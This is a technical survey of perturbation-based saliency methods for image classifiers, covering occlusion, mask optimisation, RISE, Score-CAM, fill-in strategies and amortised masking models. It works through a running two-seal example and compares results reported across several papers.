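The simplest method, which Zeiler and Fergus used, is usually called occlusion. A grey square slides across the image, and the map shows how far the class score drops at each position. With a 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time, a 224 × 224 image has 25 × 25 positions, so the map takes 625 runs of the classifier.

Occlusion tests one place at a time, so it can miss evidence that appears twice in an image. Suppose a classifier gives "seal" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph of two seals. Covering either seal lowers the probability only to 0.9, while covering both lowers it to 0.05. The occlusion map is therefore almost blank, although the seals supply nearly all the evidence. A larger square could cover both seals, but only if they are close together.

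Dabkowski and Gal define two kinds of region, which can differ for the same image. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that alone gives a confident classification. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. In an image of two seals, if "confident" means a probability of at least 0.9, one seal is enough for a confident classification, and both must be removed to prevent it.

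Dabkowski and Gal illustrate this with a photograph of seals. The smallest sufficient region shows little more than part of one seal's face, with whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, but the classifier identifies it with over 90% confidence. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it covers the evidence for all the seals.

When an image contains several objects of the same class, a map of a sufficient region will therefore often mark only one of them. The two invented seals are interchangeable, so the search may pick either one. The unmarked seal isn't evidence that the classifier missed it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count it as a fault when Grad-CAM misses a second dog, but a map of a sufficient region can be correct even if it marks only one. A map of the destroying region marks both seals, though it can't show that one would have been enough.

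### Optimising a mask

Testing every possible region is out of the question, since even an image cut into 64 pieces has $2^{64}$ subsets of pieces. Fong and Vedaldi instead use a mask of values between 0 and 1, which gradient descent can adjust in small steps. A value of 1 keeps a pixel as it is, and lower values blur it more and more. To find a destroying region, they minimise

$$\lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m))$$

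where $x$ is the image, $m$ the mask, $\Phi(x; m)$ the edited image and $f_c$ the softmax probability of class $c$. The first term is the total amount removed, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, and the second is the probability that remains. To find a sufficient region, they minimise $\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x; m))$, so that the cost falls on the pixels that stay.

Every step needs the gradient of the probability with respect to the mask. Fong and Vedaldi call the method model-agnostic. It works with any differentiable classifier, but not with one that returns only its outputs.

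Used alone, these objectives often produce masks that don't cover the object at all. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's failures, the mask is a pattern of fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it adds sharp edges to the sky and leaves the pole that it should have deleted. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that stops the classifier from recognising a tabby cat while changing the photograph almost invisibly. Such a mask is an adversarial perturbation, a small change that fools a classifier. It shows a weakness of the network but not which parts of an ordinary photograph the network uses.

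Fong and Vedaldi make such patterns harder to form. They optimise a mask of only 28 × 28 values and enlarge it eightfold with some blurring, so that neighbouring pixels can't have unrelated values. They also add a smoothness penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, and they shift the image at random by up to three pixels, so that a pattern has to work in slightly different positions. The objective becomes

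$$\lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[ f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot - \tau); m)) \right]$$

where $\nabla m(u)$ is the change in the mask around position $u$ and $\tau$ is the random shift. They set $\beta$ to 3 and run 300 steps per image.

Since the result is an edit to the image, anyone can check it by making a similar edit by hand. In a picture that ImageNet labels "chocolate sauce", the mask marked the spoon and not the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each in turn and found that the spoon mattered more. ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce appear to contain more spoons than jars, so the map probably revealed a shortcut that the classifier had learned. The same check can also provide evidence against a map. Another method had highlighted a truck's back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck"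 from 0.717 to 0.850.

### Fixing the area in advance

The weight $\lambda$ has no natural value, and changing it can change which region is found. Suppose each of the two invented seals fills a tenth of the image and $\lambda$ multiplies the fraction of the image kept. The objective for a sufficient region then favours keeping both seals if $\lambda$ is below 0.5, one seal if it is between 0.5 and 8.5, and nothing if it is above 8.5. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) argue more generally, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, that there is no clear way to compare masks found with different weights, because the classifier's response, the area and the smoothness have no common unit.

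Their remedy is to fix the area and optimise only the class score:

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\ \lVert m \rVert_1 = a|\Omega|}{\mathrm{argmax}} S^c(m \otimes x), \qquad a^* = \min\{a : S^c(m_a \otimes x) \geq S_0\}$$

Here $|\Omega|$ is the number of pixels, $a$ the fraction to keep, $\mathcal{M}$ a set of smooth masks and $m \otimes x$ the image with everything outside the mask blurred. The mask $m_a$ is the best one of its size, and $a^*$ is the smallest area whose best mask reaches a chosen score $S_0$. The method enforces the area constraint by sorting the mask's values and penalising any departure from a list of zeros followed by $a|\Omega|$ ones. The masks consist of soft-edged discs, so they are smooth without a separate penalty.

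Fong and colleagues tried six region sizes between 5% and 80% of the image, with 1,600 optimisation steps for each, and used the whole image's score as the threshold. For a picture of a porcupine, keeping the best 15% of the image and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the whole image.

The smallest adequate area still depends on the threshold $S_0$. In the two-seal example, with the probability as the score, it is 10% of the image for a threshold of 0.9 and 20% for 0.95. But a threshold is easier to interpret than $\lambda$ because it is the score that the region has to reach. By definition, no mask smaller than $a^*$ reaches it, but the area found in practice may be larger than $a^*$ because gradient descent can stop at a mask that isn't the best of its size.

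Fong and colleagues also found that larger masks give scores at least as high as smaller ones for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images, and they conclude that networks mostly add up evidence as more of the image becomes visible. This test is easy to pass because it covers only areas below $a^*$. With the six areas listed above, an image whose $a^*$ is 10% or less has no pair of areas to compare.

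A hybrid objective maximises the score inside the mask minus the score outside it, which favours a region that is both sufficient and destroying. In the two-seal example, keeping one seal gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and keeping both gives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the best mask covers both. Dabkowski and Gal train their masking model towards a similar goal. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained masking models with the two goals separately and together. For a fixed classifier, the error in locating objects was about 40% with either goal alone and 35.7% with both.

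### Averaging over random masks

Another approach, RISE, does without optimisation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, show the classifier many randomly masked copies of an image and average the masks, giving more weight to those that produced a high score. The value of pixel $u$ is

$$R(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x \odot M) \mid M(u) = 1 \right] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(u)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(u)$$

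where $M_1, \dots, M_N$ are the random masks and $x \odot M$ is the image multiplied by a mask, which turns the removed pixels black. Each mask starts as a small grid whose cells are switched on independently with probability $p$. The method then enlarges the grid smoothly and shifts it by a random amount. Masks of this kind need fewer samples than masks that vary from pixel to pixel, and they contain no fine patterns that might fool the classifier. RISE needs only the classifier's outputs.

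*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, ignoring the masks' soft edges, a pixel's value in RISE is the mean prediction over all the masks that include it. In the two-seal example, the four equally likely masks keep both seals, only the left one, only the right one, or neither. The left seal is visible in two of them, where the predicted probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9, so its value is 0.925. The right seal gets the same value, so RISE marks both equally, but the map doesn't show that one seal would have been enough.

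A patch of water that makes no difference to the classifier has a value of 0.70, the mean over all four masks, rather than zero, so only the contrast between the seals and the water is informative. This contrast depends on $p$, the probability that each seal is visible. At $p = 0.9$, the values are 0.945 for the seals and 0.932 for the water, so the seals almost vanish unless the map is rescaled. At $p = 0.1$, the values are 0.905 and 0.212.

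Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a photograph of several sheep in which a ResNet-50 network also detected a cow. The maps showed that the network recognised only the white sheep as sheep and mistook the black one for a cow. The researchers suggest that the network's training data may have contained few black sheep.

Score-CAM uses the classifier's own feature maps as masks. It enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by it and runs the classifier on the result. The resulting class score determines the feature map's weight in the weighted sum, replacing Grad-CAM's averaged gradient. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Score-CAM as partly bridging activation maps and perturbation testing. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, Score-CAM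 needs 512 masked images, one per feature map. Because it tests each feature map alone, two maps that matter only in combination can both get low weights.

### Where the search begins

A mask search can go wrong if it starts from the untouched image. In the two-seal picture, blurring a little of one seal hardly changes the probability, so the gradient at that point does little to guide the search towards a destroying region. Fong and Vedaldi instead start by blurring a circle at the centre of the image, the smallest that achieves 99% of the drop in score that blurring the whole image would cause.

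Gu and colleagues examine where a search should start when it uses whole pieces of the image, about 64 per image. The standard greedy search begins with the piece that gives the highest probability when shown alone, then repeatedly adds the piece that raises the probability most, until it has ranked them all. This takes about 4,100 runs of the classifier. Greedy search can miss pieces that work only in combination, such as two halves of a face that are unrecognisable apart.

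Gu and colleagues propose two ways of choosing a better starting set. CoPAIR merges the pieces into about 16 groups, tests the groups singly and in pairs, and passes the most useful pieces of the best combination to the greedy search. TRACE looks directly for a good set of eight pieces. In each of five rounds, it draws 32 random sets, keeps the best seven, and makes the pieces in those sets more likely to appear in the next draw. TRACE therefore tests at most 160 of roughly 4.4 billion possible sets, and they do not claim that it finds the best one.

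Two scores are used to compare the rankings. The insertion score is the average probability as pieces are added in order of importance, and the deletion score is the average as pieces are removed in that order. A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. These are the results for two classifiers on images they classified correctly. CLIP RN101 comes from a model trained to match images with text.

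| Search | CLIP RN101: insertion | CLIP RN101: deletion | ResNet-101: insertion | ResNet-101: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 | 0.841 | 0.130 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.704 | 0.075 | 0.839 | 0.145 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 0.848 | 0.142 |

Insertion improved in three of the four comparisons with plain greedy search, and deletion got worse in all four. A likely reason is that both methods judge a starting set only by the probability it produces when shown alone, so they favour sufficient regions. A set containing one whole seal would score very well, but removing it would leave the other seal in view. Gu and colleagues claim a new state of the art in faithful attribution, but for these classifiers the claim holds for insertion and not deletion.

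The starting set affects the result. In a separate test on 100 images with a third classifier, starting from random sets lowered the insertion score from 0.839 to about 0.826, while starting from TRACE's sets raised it to 0.872. But TRACE's sets are not very stable. The first four pieces of an eight-piece mask overlapped by an average of only 43% with the mask TRACE found when limited to four pieces. Random sampling may explain part of this, but low overlap would also be expected if many images have several sufficient regions, in which case a compact mask may be one of several correct answers.

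### What to put in the gap

Every perturbation method has to replace the pixels it removes, and the replacement can add evidence for another class. The green patch that Dabkowski and Gal warn about may raise the score of a class often seen with grass, such as "giraffe". Suppose the scores are 5 for "seal", 3 for another class and 0 for "giraffe", which gives "seal" a probability of 0.88. If a green patch raises the giraffe score to 6 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of "seal" falls to 0.26. The map would mark the removed region as important, although removing it took away no evidence for "seal".

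The shape of a region can mislead a classifier too. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of an image on a plain background may look like a balloon. The common fill-ins have different weaknesses:

| Fill-in | Evidence it can leave behind | Evidence it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | none inside the gap | sharp edges, a telling colour or shape |
| Noise | none inside the gap | sharp contrasts that an optimised mask can exploit |
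| Blur | broad colours and shapes, as in a seashore or mountains | little fine detail |
| Generated content | the object itself, if the generator restores it | anything else the generator invents |

Fong and Vedaldi mostly use blur, because constant colours and noise produce adversarial masks more easily. But a classifier can often use the surroundings to recognise a small blurred region. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore use blur when they add pixels to an image and a constant colour when they remove them.

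In 2019, Chang and co-workers proposed filling the removed region with content generated by a network trained to complete images. This is meant to keep the edited image realistic, so that the classifier responds more as it normally would. If the network replaced a polar bear with plausible snow and the classifier still answered "polar bear", that would be good evidence that the classifier was relying on the snow. But the result also depends on the generator, which may put a bear back in the gap because it has learned that bears and snow go together.

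Phang and colleagues tested several ways to fill in removed pixels while training masking models for a fixed classifier. The localisation error was 36.1% when the pixels were set to zero and 36.2% when they were blurred. It was higher with generated content, at 39.4% for the generator that Chang and co-workers had used and 39.6% for another. The first generator may have been at a disadvantage because it had been trained only on rectangular gaps. Generated content didn't help the masks locate the object in these tests, but localisation error doesn't measure whether it made the masks more faithful to the classifier.

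One safeguard is to find a mask with one fill-in and test it with others. Fong and Vedaldi learned masks with blur on 5,000 ImageNet images, simplified them into plain shapes, and then removed the marked regions using blur, constant colour or noise. The classifier's probabilities fell quickly with all three, so the masks' effect did not depend only on a quirk of blurring.

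## The network that draws the mask in one pass

Fong and Vedaldi's method runs a new mask search for every image. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a second network, the masking model, on a large set of images. After training, this network returns a mask for any image and class in one forward pass. Later authors call such methods amortised, because they spread the computation used in training over all the maps that follow.

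### The objective

For an image $X$, a class $c$ and a mask $M$, the masking model learns to minimise

$$L(M) = -\log p_{\text{in}} + \lambda_3\, p_{\text{out}}^{\lambda_4} + \lambda_1\,TV(M) + \lambda_2\,AV(M)$$

Here $p_{\text{in}} = f_c(\Phi(X, M))$ is the softmax probability of the class when the classifier is given only the part of the image that the mask keeps, and $p_{\text{out}} = f_c(\Phi(X, 1-M))$ is the probability when that part is removed. The function $\Phi(X, M) = X \odot M + A \odot (1-M)$ keeps the image where the mask is 1 and replaces it with a fill-in $A$ where the mask is 0.

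The smoothness term, $TV(M)$, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. It penalises fine patterns, including adversarial masks. $AV(M)$ is the mean of the mask and penalises large regions. The logarithm is the preservation term, which is small when the masked-in part alone is sufficient for the classifier to recognise the class. The term with $p_{\text{out}}$ is the removal term, which is small when removing that part destroys the classifier's ability to recognise the class. Dabkowski and Gal look for a region that meets both conditions.

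The two-seal example shows how the terms work together. The classifier gave "seal" a probability of 0.95 with both seals in view, 0.9 with one and 0.05 with none. With the published settings of $\lambda_3 = 5$ and $\lambda_4 = 0.3$, four possible masks cost:

| What the mask keeps | Preservation term | Removal term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.00 | 4.92 | 7.92 |
| One seal | 0.11 | 4.84 | 4.95 |
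| Both seals | 0.05 | 2.04 | 2.09 |
| The whole image | 0.05 | 2.04 | 2.09 |

The preservation term scores a mask of one seal almost the same as a mask of both, so without the removal term, the area penalty could easily lead the model to leave one out. Only the area term favors a mask of the two seals over a mask of the whole image. The preservation term is needed to rule out regions whose removal ruins the classification but which aren't enough for it on their own. Covering the seals' eyes, for example, might stop the classifier from recognizing the seals, but it might not recognize them from the eyes alone.

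The exponent $\lambda_4$ keeps the removal term sensitive to the class probability when that probability is already low. Lowering the probability from 0.05 to 0.001 reduces the term by about 1.4. With an exponent of 1, the reduction would be only 0.25, and training would do little to make the mask remove the last traces of the class.

The other two published weights, $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, are hard to reconcile with the formulas. The mean of a mask is at most 1, so the weighted area term could not exceed 0.001. The weighted smoothness term, a sum over all neighbouring pairs, would be about 4,000 for a sharp-edged square 100 pixels wide. The code presumably scales these terms differently, and anyone who rebuilds the method from the formulas will have to retune the weights.

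### The architecture

The masking model is a U-Net, a network that reduces an image to coarse feature maps and then enlarges them step by step, adding finer maps back in. The encoder, which does the reducing, is a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet images, and its weights stay fixed. It produces feature maps at five scales. For a 224 × 224 image, the coarsest is a grid of 7 × 7 cells.

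The class enters at this coarsest scale. Each cell $(i,j)$ holds a list of numbers $X_{ij}$, one from each feature map. The model learns an equally long list $C_s$, called an embedding, for every class $s$. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and passes the sum through a sigmoid $\sigma$, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$Y_{ij} = X_{ij}\,\sigma(X_{ij}^{T} C_s)$$

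A sum of 3 scales every value in the cell to 95% of its size, and a sum of −3 scales every value to 5%. This step roughly locates the class.

Three upsampling blocks then refine the result. Each doubles the resolution, attaches the encoder's feature maps of the same size and processes them together, so the grid grows from 7 × 7 to 56 × 56 cells. A last layer reduces everything to two channels, $C_0$ and $C_1$, and the mask is

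$$M = \frac{|C_0|}{|C_0| + |C_1|}$$

Values of 3 and 1 in a cell, for example, give 0.75. Dabkowski and Gal chose this unusual formula because training worked badly with a sigmoid or a similar function. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the mask fourfold to the size of the image.

The mask has 56 × 56 cells, so it is much finer than a Grad-CAM++ map with 14 × 14 or 7 × 7. But its outlines come largely from the encoder's finer feature maps, which don't pass through the class filter. A crisp edge around a dog therefore shows only that the encoder can detect the edge, and the classifier under study may not depend on it.

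### Training, and the failures it has to prevent

Dabkowski and Gal trained masking models for three classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50) on 250,000 images from the ImageNet training set. Each classifier needs its own masking model, because only the classifier's responses differ from one training run to another.

When they always supplied the correct label, the model learned to ignore it and mask the dominant object. They fixed this by supplying a false label 30% of the time and applying only the area penalty in those cases. The best mask for a false label is then empty, so the model has to use the label. They also helped the model learn the embeddings faster by pushing the highest sigmoid value in the image up for a correct label and down for a false one.

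The fill-in is random because the model could adapt to the quirks of a single kind. Half the time it is a strongly blurred copy of the image, and otherwise it is a random colour with noise. Dabkowski and Gal say this greatly improved the masks.

Training with false labels would tend to make the masking model hide the evidence behind a classifier's false detections. The classifier's output isn't used in those cases, and the model learns to leave the mask empty when a class is absent according to the dataset's labels. If a classifier mistakes a husky in the snow for a wolf, a user would want the map for "wolf", but the model would tend to leave it blank. In one published example, the model produces no mask for "Irish setter" in a picture without one, which is right if the classifier doesn't detect a setter either.

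### In what sense the classifier is a black box

The title of the paper calls the classifiers black boxes, but training requires their gradients. To improve a mask, the masking model has to know how the probability would respond to a change in each mask value. For an edited image $E = \Phi(X, M)$, the chain rule gives this at pixel $u$ as

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial M_u} = \sum_{\text{channel}} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial E_u}\,(X_u - A_u)$$

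The first factor is the gradient of the class probability with respect to the pixels of the edited image. Simonyan and his co-authors displayed a similar gradient as a map, but they used the class score and the unedited image. As with Fong and Vedaldi's mask search, this doesn't require knowing the classifier's layers, but the classifier must be differentiable and the software must be able to backpropagate through it.

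After training, the masking model doesn't need the classifier, or even its prediction. This is convenient, but it makes the map a forecast of what the classifier would respond to, based on its behaviour on other images. Replacing the classifier would not change the maps.

### What a map costs

| Method | Work for each map | Training for each classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | one forward and one backward pass | none |
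| Mask search | usually over 100 forward and backward passes | none |
| RISE | thousands of forward passes | none |
| Masking model | one forward pass of the masking model | on 250,000 images |

The masking model is about as complex as a ResNet-50 and processed more than 100 images a second on a standard 2017 graphics card. Dabkowski and Gal suggest using it on video, for instance to explain the classifiers in autonomous vehicles as they run. They concede that gradient methods are also fast enough for real-time use, but criticize the quality of the maps these methods produce. Speed is therefore an advantage of the masking model over mask search and RISE, but not over Grad-CAM++.

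*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a masking model called AHA and times it against other methods. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional classifier, a map took 0.004 seconds with Grad-CAM, 0.005 with AHA, 0.019 with Grad-CAM++ and 0.82 with Score-CAM. For a vision transformer, AHA took 0.016 seconds, while MDA, which searches separately for each image, took 13.6.

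Training AHA for that transformer took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards. Schinagl and colleagues calculate that AHA saves time overall after about 1,200 maps compared with MDA, and after 14,000 to 19,000 compared with two faster perturbation methods. They compare hours of training on four cards with seconds of mapping on one. Counting each card's time separately would roughly quadruple the numbers, to about 5,000 maps and 56,000 to 77,000. Training AHA makes sense for a classifier that processes images all day, but not for someone who wants to inspect a few hundred mistakes.

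### Does the mask describe the classifier or the object?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a learned mask predictor adds a second model "whose own validity must be verified". The most serious worry is that the masking model may have learned to outline objects instead of showing what this particular classifier uses. Outlining the object satisfies the objective well for any competent classifier, since the classifier can usually recognize the object on its own and usually can't recognize the image once the object is removed. The design makes this solution easy to find because the encoder has already learned ImageNet's classes, the masking model receives the correct label, and similar classes, such as related breeds of dog, end up with similar embeddings.

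For the polar bear classifier that relies on snow, the objective rewards a mask over the snow. Removing the bear instead would leave the snow in view and keep the probability high, which the objective penalizes. But the masking model can learn this only from training images on which the classifier relies on snow. If the classifier did so for a few unusual pictures and relied on the bear in the rest, a model that had learned to mask the bear would be wrong about those few, but its training loss would be only slightly higher.

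Some of Dabkowski and Gal's results suggest that the classifier influences the masks. The masking model trained on AlexNet produced larger and stronger masks than the other two, possibly because AlexNet needs more evidence. For "ski" and "bearskin", the masks included some of the surroundings as well as the named object. A model that only outlined objects would have done neither. But the masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, which could be because the two classifiers use the same evidence or because the two masking models learned the same objects.

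Dabkowski and Gal tested whether their method needs a pretrained encoder, which might bring its own biases into the masks. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. They built a smaller masking model, started it from random weights and trained it for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, on a classifier with 92% accuracy. A person could easily recognise the objects in the example masks, and Dabkowski and Gal conclude that the method doesn't need a pretrained network.

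That much is plausible, although Dabkowski and Gal show only examples and no scores. But it doesn't answer the larger objection, because a network can also learn to outline objects from scratch, and we would expect to see recognisable objects in either case. They acknowledge that their model might have its own biases, which they leave to future work. A more telling experiment would train one masking model on a normal classifier and another on a classifier with a known shortcut, and compare the masks.

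### Masks for any classifier

In *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) aim to map everything that any classifier could use, rather than only what a single classifier uses. They imagine a dataset in which every picture consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier could use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy. A correct map for either classifier would cover half of the picture, while the map they want would cover both halves. They also give the example of medical images, where a doctor may want to see all the signs of a disease, not just those that one network learned.

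The method alternates between training the classifier and the masking model. The classifier takes a small training step on whole images and on images with the masked region removed, so it learns to use whatever evidence the mask has missed. The masking model, which receives no class label, then takes a step against a classifier drawn from a pool of earlier and current versions. It is trained to make that classifier as uncertain as possible once the region is removed, with a penalty on the region's area.

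For comparison, Żołna and colleagues trained the same model against a fixed classifier. Its localisation error was 53.5%, while the classifier-agnostic version's was 36.1%. The fixed-classifier masks were adversarial. Most classifiers failed when the marked region was removed, but a simple program that filled the gap from the surrounding pixels restored much of their accuracy, so the remaining pixels still contained evidence for the correct class.

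This result qualifies an argument by Dabkowski and Gal, who expected a network to limit adversarial masks because it produces some patterns more easily than others. The fixed-classifier model of Żołna and colleagues was also a network, but it lacked the smoothness term, the preservation term and the random fill-ins, so these probably do more than the network itself to limit such masks. Żołna and colleagues consider these additions a drawback because they give the objective several weights that need careful tuning.

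The classifier-agnostic masks also locate objects from classes that neither network has seen. After training on 800 of ImageNet's classes, the model had localisation errors of 37.9% to 40.0% on three groups of unseen classes, compared with 35.6% to 39.0% for a model trained on all 1,000. This is impressive object detection, but the classifier has no score for an unseen class, so the mask had no decision to explain. Training a network to hide evidence from classifiers can therefore produce a general object finder, which is the premise of the objection to masking models.

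### Which parts of the recipe matter

Phang and colleagues rebuilt this family of methods in a common form to find out which ingredients matter. Their masking model is much simpler than a U-Net. It reads the feature maps of the classifier itself, a ResNet-50, and turns them into a mask with two convolutional layers. It receives no label, since users often want an explanation when they don't know the right answer. They changed one ingredient at a time and chose the best version by localisation error, shown here in per cent:

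| Training goal | Fixed classifier | Continually trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the class when only the region is visible | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Lower the class's probability when the region is gone | 41.2 | 34.0 |
| Make the classifier uncertain when the region is gone | 39.7 | 34.3 |
| Keep the class, and lower its probability | 38.0 | 33.8 |
| Keep the class, and make the classifier uncertain | 35.7 | 33.4 |

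For a fixed classifier, combining preservation and removal goals works best. For removal, aiming to make the classifier uncertain works better than aiming for a low probability of the class, as Dabkowski and Gal do. Żołna and colleagues suggest this is probably because a mask can lower the probability of one dog breed by making the animal look like another, without hiding the dog. With continually trained classifiers, these choices matter less as long as the training includes a removal goal.

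The best masks used only the last two of the classifier's five blocks of layers. A mask built from the first block alone had an error of 48.2% for a fixed classifier, even though its grid is the finest. Information about the object's location apparently matters more than resolution.

Training the classifier along with the masking model improved localisation except when preservation was the only goal. On the official validation images, the final versions had errors of 35.8% with continual training and 39.7% with a fixed classifier. But Phang and colleagues stress that the fixed version identifies regions that matter to a given classifier, while the continually trained one identifies regions that could matter to any classifier. They warn that the latter may be unsuitable for interpreting a specific network.

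In the polar bear example, the original classifier relies on the snow and ignores the bear. If a mask removes the snow, continual training teaches the classifier to recognise the bear as well, and the mask grows to cover both. The larger mask shows all the evidence in the picture and gets a better localisation score, but it no longer shows that the original classifier ignored the bear.

Phang and colleagues also found that a masking model needs little training data. With ten images from each of the 1,000 classes, the continually trained version had a localisation error of 38.5%, which is 2.7 points higher than that of the fully trained model. The abstract gives the increase as 0.7 points because it compares the result with a model trained for a single pass through the full data. The variety of classes mattered more than the number of images, since ten images from every class worked better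 than 125 images from each of 100 classes.

So little training is probably enough because the classifier's late layers already indicate where the object is, and the masking model only has to extract this information. The method therefore takes little compute, but this also suggests that good localisation is not difficult for a masking model. Phang and colleagues say that, given this result, researchers should reconsider both the methods and the scores used to judge them.

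They put their masks through three checks that others had proposed:

- They removed the most salient pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers on what was left. Accuracy fell steeply, and more so with the continually trained version.
- They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The maps became less and less like the original ones.
- They compared maps for a normal classifier with maps for one trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlations were between −0.07 and 0.13.

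Both versions passed the checks, but this only partly answers the objection. A model that only outlined objects would pass the first check, because removing whole objects from the training images would also make new classifiers fail. In the second, random weights scramble the feature maps that the masking model reads, so its output would change even if it normally only outlined objects. The third is better evidence that the masks depend on what the classifier has learned. But a classifier trained on shuffled labels doesn't learn to represent objects normally, so the check doesn't show whether a mask would reveal a shortcut in an otherwise good classifier.

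Once trained, Dabkowski and Gal's masking model does not use the classifier, so the second check, randomising the classifier's weights, would leave its maps unchanged. The check would be informative only if a new masking model were trained on each randomised classifier.

### Later amortised explainers

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) also uses a single forward pass, but its network predicts Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a result among the players who produced it. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added to those already present, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. In the two-seal picture, adding either seal first raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.9, and adding the other raises it to 0.95. Each seal comes first in half the orders, so each gets a value of 0.45,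 the average of 0.85 and 0.05. The two values add up to 0.9, the difference between the probability with both seals and the probability with neither.

Computing exact values for many features is impractical because the number of subsets grows exponentially. FastSHAP never needs them for training. It draws a random subset $s$ of the features, hides the rest and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(v(s) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in s} \phi_i\Big)^2\right]$$

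where $v(s)$ is the model's output with only $s$ visible and $\phi_i$ is the explainer's value for feature $i$. The subsets follow a particular distribution, and the values must add up to the total change in output. Under these conditions, Jethani and colleagues prove that a flexible enough explainer with enough data would learn the exact Shapley values.

FastSHAP's loss uses the model's outputs but not its gradients, so unlike Dabkowski and Gal's method, it also works with models that have no gradients, such as decision trees. Its accuracy can also be measured, because it estimates a defined quantity, the Shapley value. Jethani and colleagues used slow computation to get near-exact values for tables of census, news, bankruptcy and marketing data. On these tables, standard sampling methods needed roughly 200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the accuracy of FastSHAP's single pass. Even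 an accurate Shapley value depends on how the features are hidden. By default, FastSHAP trains an additional network to imitate the model on incomplete inputs, and that network also needs to be checked.

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, stayed closer to the original idea. Their explainer produces a separate mask for every class at once, so it needs no class as input. It is also trained to make masks that preserve the classifier's prediction, leave the classifier uncertain when the highlighted region is removed, and are smooth and limited in area. Training passes gradients back through the classifier. The area penalty sets an upper and a lower limit for each mask to allow for objects of different sizes. They trained the explainer from scratch because the pretrained weights normally used with its architecture come from object segmentation, and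 what those weights had learned could leak into the masks.

To check whether the masks were specific to their class, they showed the classifier pictures containing a cat through the mask for "dog". The mean probability of "cat" was 6%, compared with 61% through the mask for "cat". When they trained the same explainer with Dabkowski and Gal's objective, the mean was 59% through the "dog" mask and 73% through the "cat" mask, so the two masks were nearly interchangeable. This shows that the objective alone doesn't keep the classes apart, but it isn't quite a fair test of the older method, which relies on false labels and a class input to do that.

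For "train", the explainer of Stalder and colleagues marked the tracks as well as the train, as did all the other methods they compared. A learned explainer can therefore pick up context that the classifier probably uses. But Stalder and colleagues also report that classifiers may become slightly less accurate on masked images, and suggest that this is because the masks remove background cues. If so, the masks leave out some of the evidence the classifiers use, and the tight outlines that make the masks look good may be the reason.

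*Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic (2025)* modifies an existing classifier to produce explanations too, so that one network gives both the prediction and the map. The paper compares this network with a separate explainer that has the same architecture and was trained on the same explanations. The combined network matched the reference explanations more closely in 37 of 40 comparisons, and it needs one forward pass, while the separate explainer and its classifier need two.

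AHA, the 2026 masking model of Schinagl and colleagues, builds directly on Dabkowski and Gal's. It also combines a frozen, pretrained encoder with a learned embedding for each class, but it trains directly on the insertion and deletion scores. It averages its map over a grid of random fineness and ranks the grid cells with a smooth approximation to sorting, because true sorting provides no useful gradient. The encoder is DINOv3, a large general-purpose vision network, so the concern about borrowed knowledge of objects also applies here.

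Schinagl and colleagues tested how much such an explainer depends on its classifier by training one for each of two vision transformers and then swapping them. The insertion score minus the deletion score fell from 0.715 to 0.650 for one classifier and from 0.723 to 0.683 for the other. On the first classifier, even the swapped explainer scored higher than MDA, which had searched that classifier directly and scored 0.624. The swap used only correctly classified images, on which the two transformers may well rely on the same parts of the object. Still, most of the score evidently doesn't depend on training the explainer for the particular classifier.

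In another experiment, Schinagl and colleagues gave a vision transformer a known shortcut by training it for one more epoch with a small white circle in every picture of sunglasses. The altered classifier then classified all sunglasses pictures with the circle correctly. An explainer trained on the unaltered classifier highlighted ordinary features of the class in these pictures but not the circle. When the researchers adjusted the explainer on each picture with up to five gradient steps through the altered classifier, the maps gradually shifted to the circle.

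The published examples show that a fast map can look plausible even when it is out of date. They don't show whether an explainer trained on the altered classifier from the start would have found the circle in one pass, the most important case for the objection. The correction also brings back computation that amortisation was meant to avoid. Three gradient steps raised the time per map from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds and required the classifier's gradients again.

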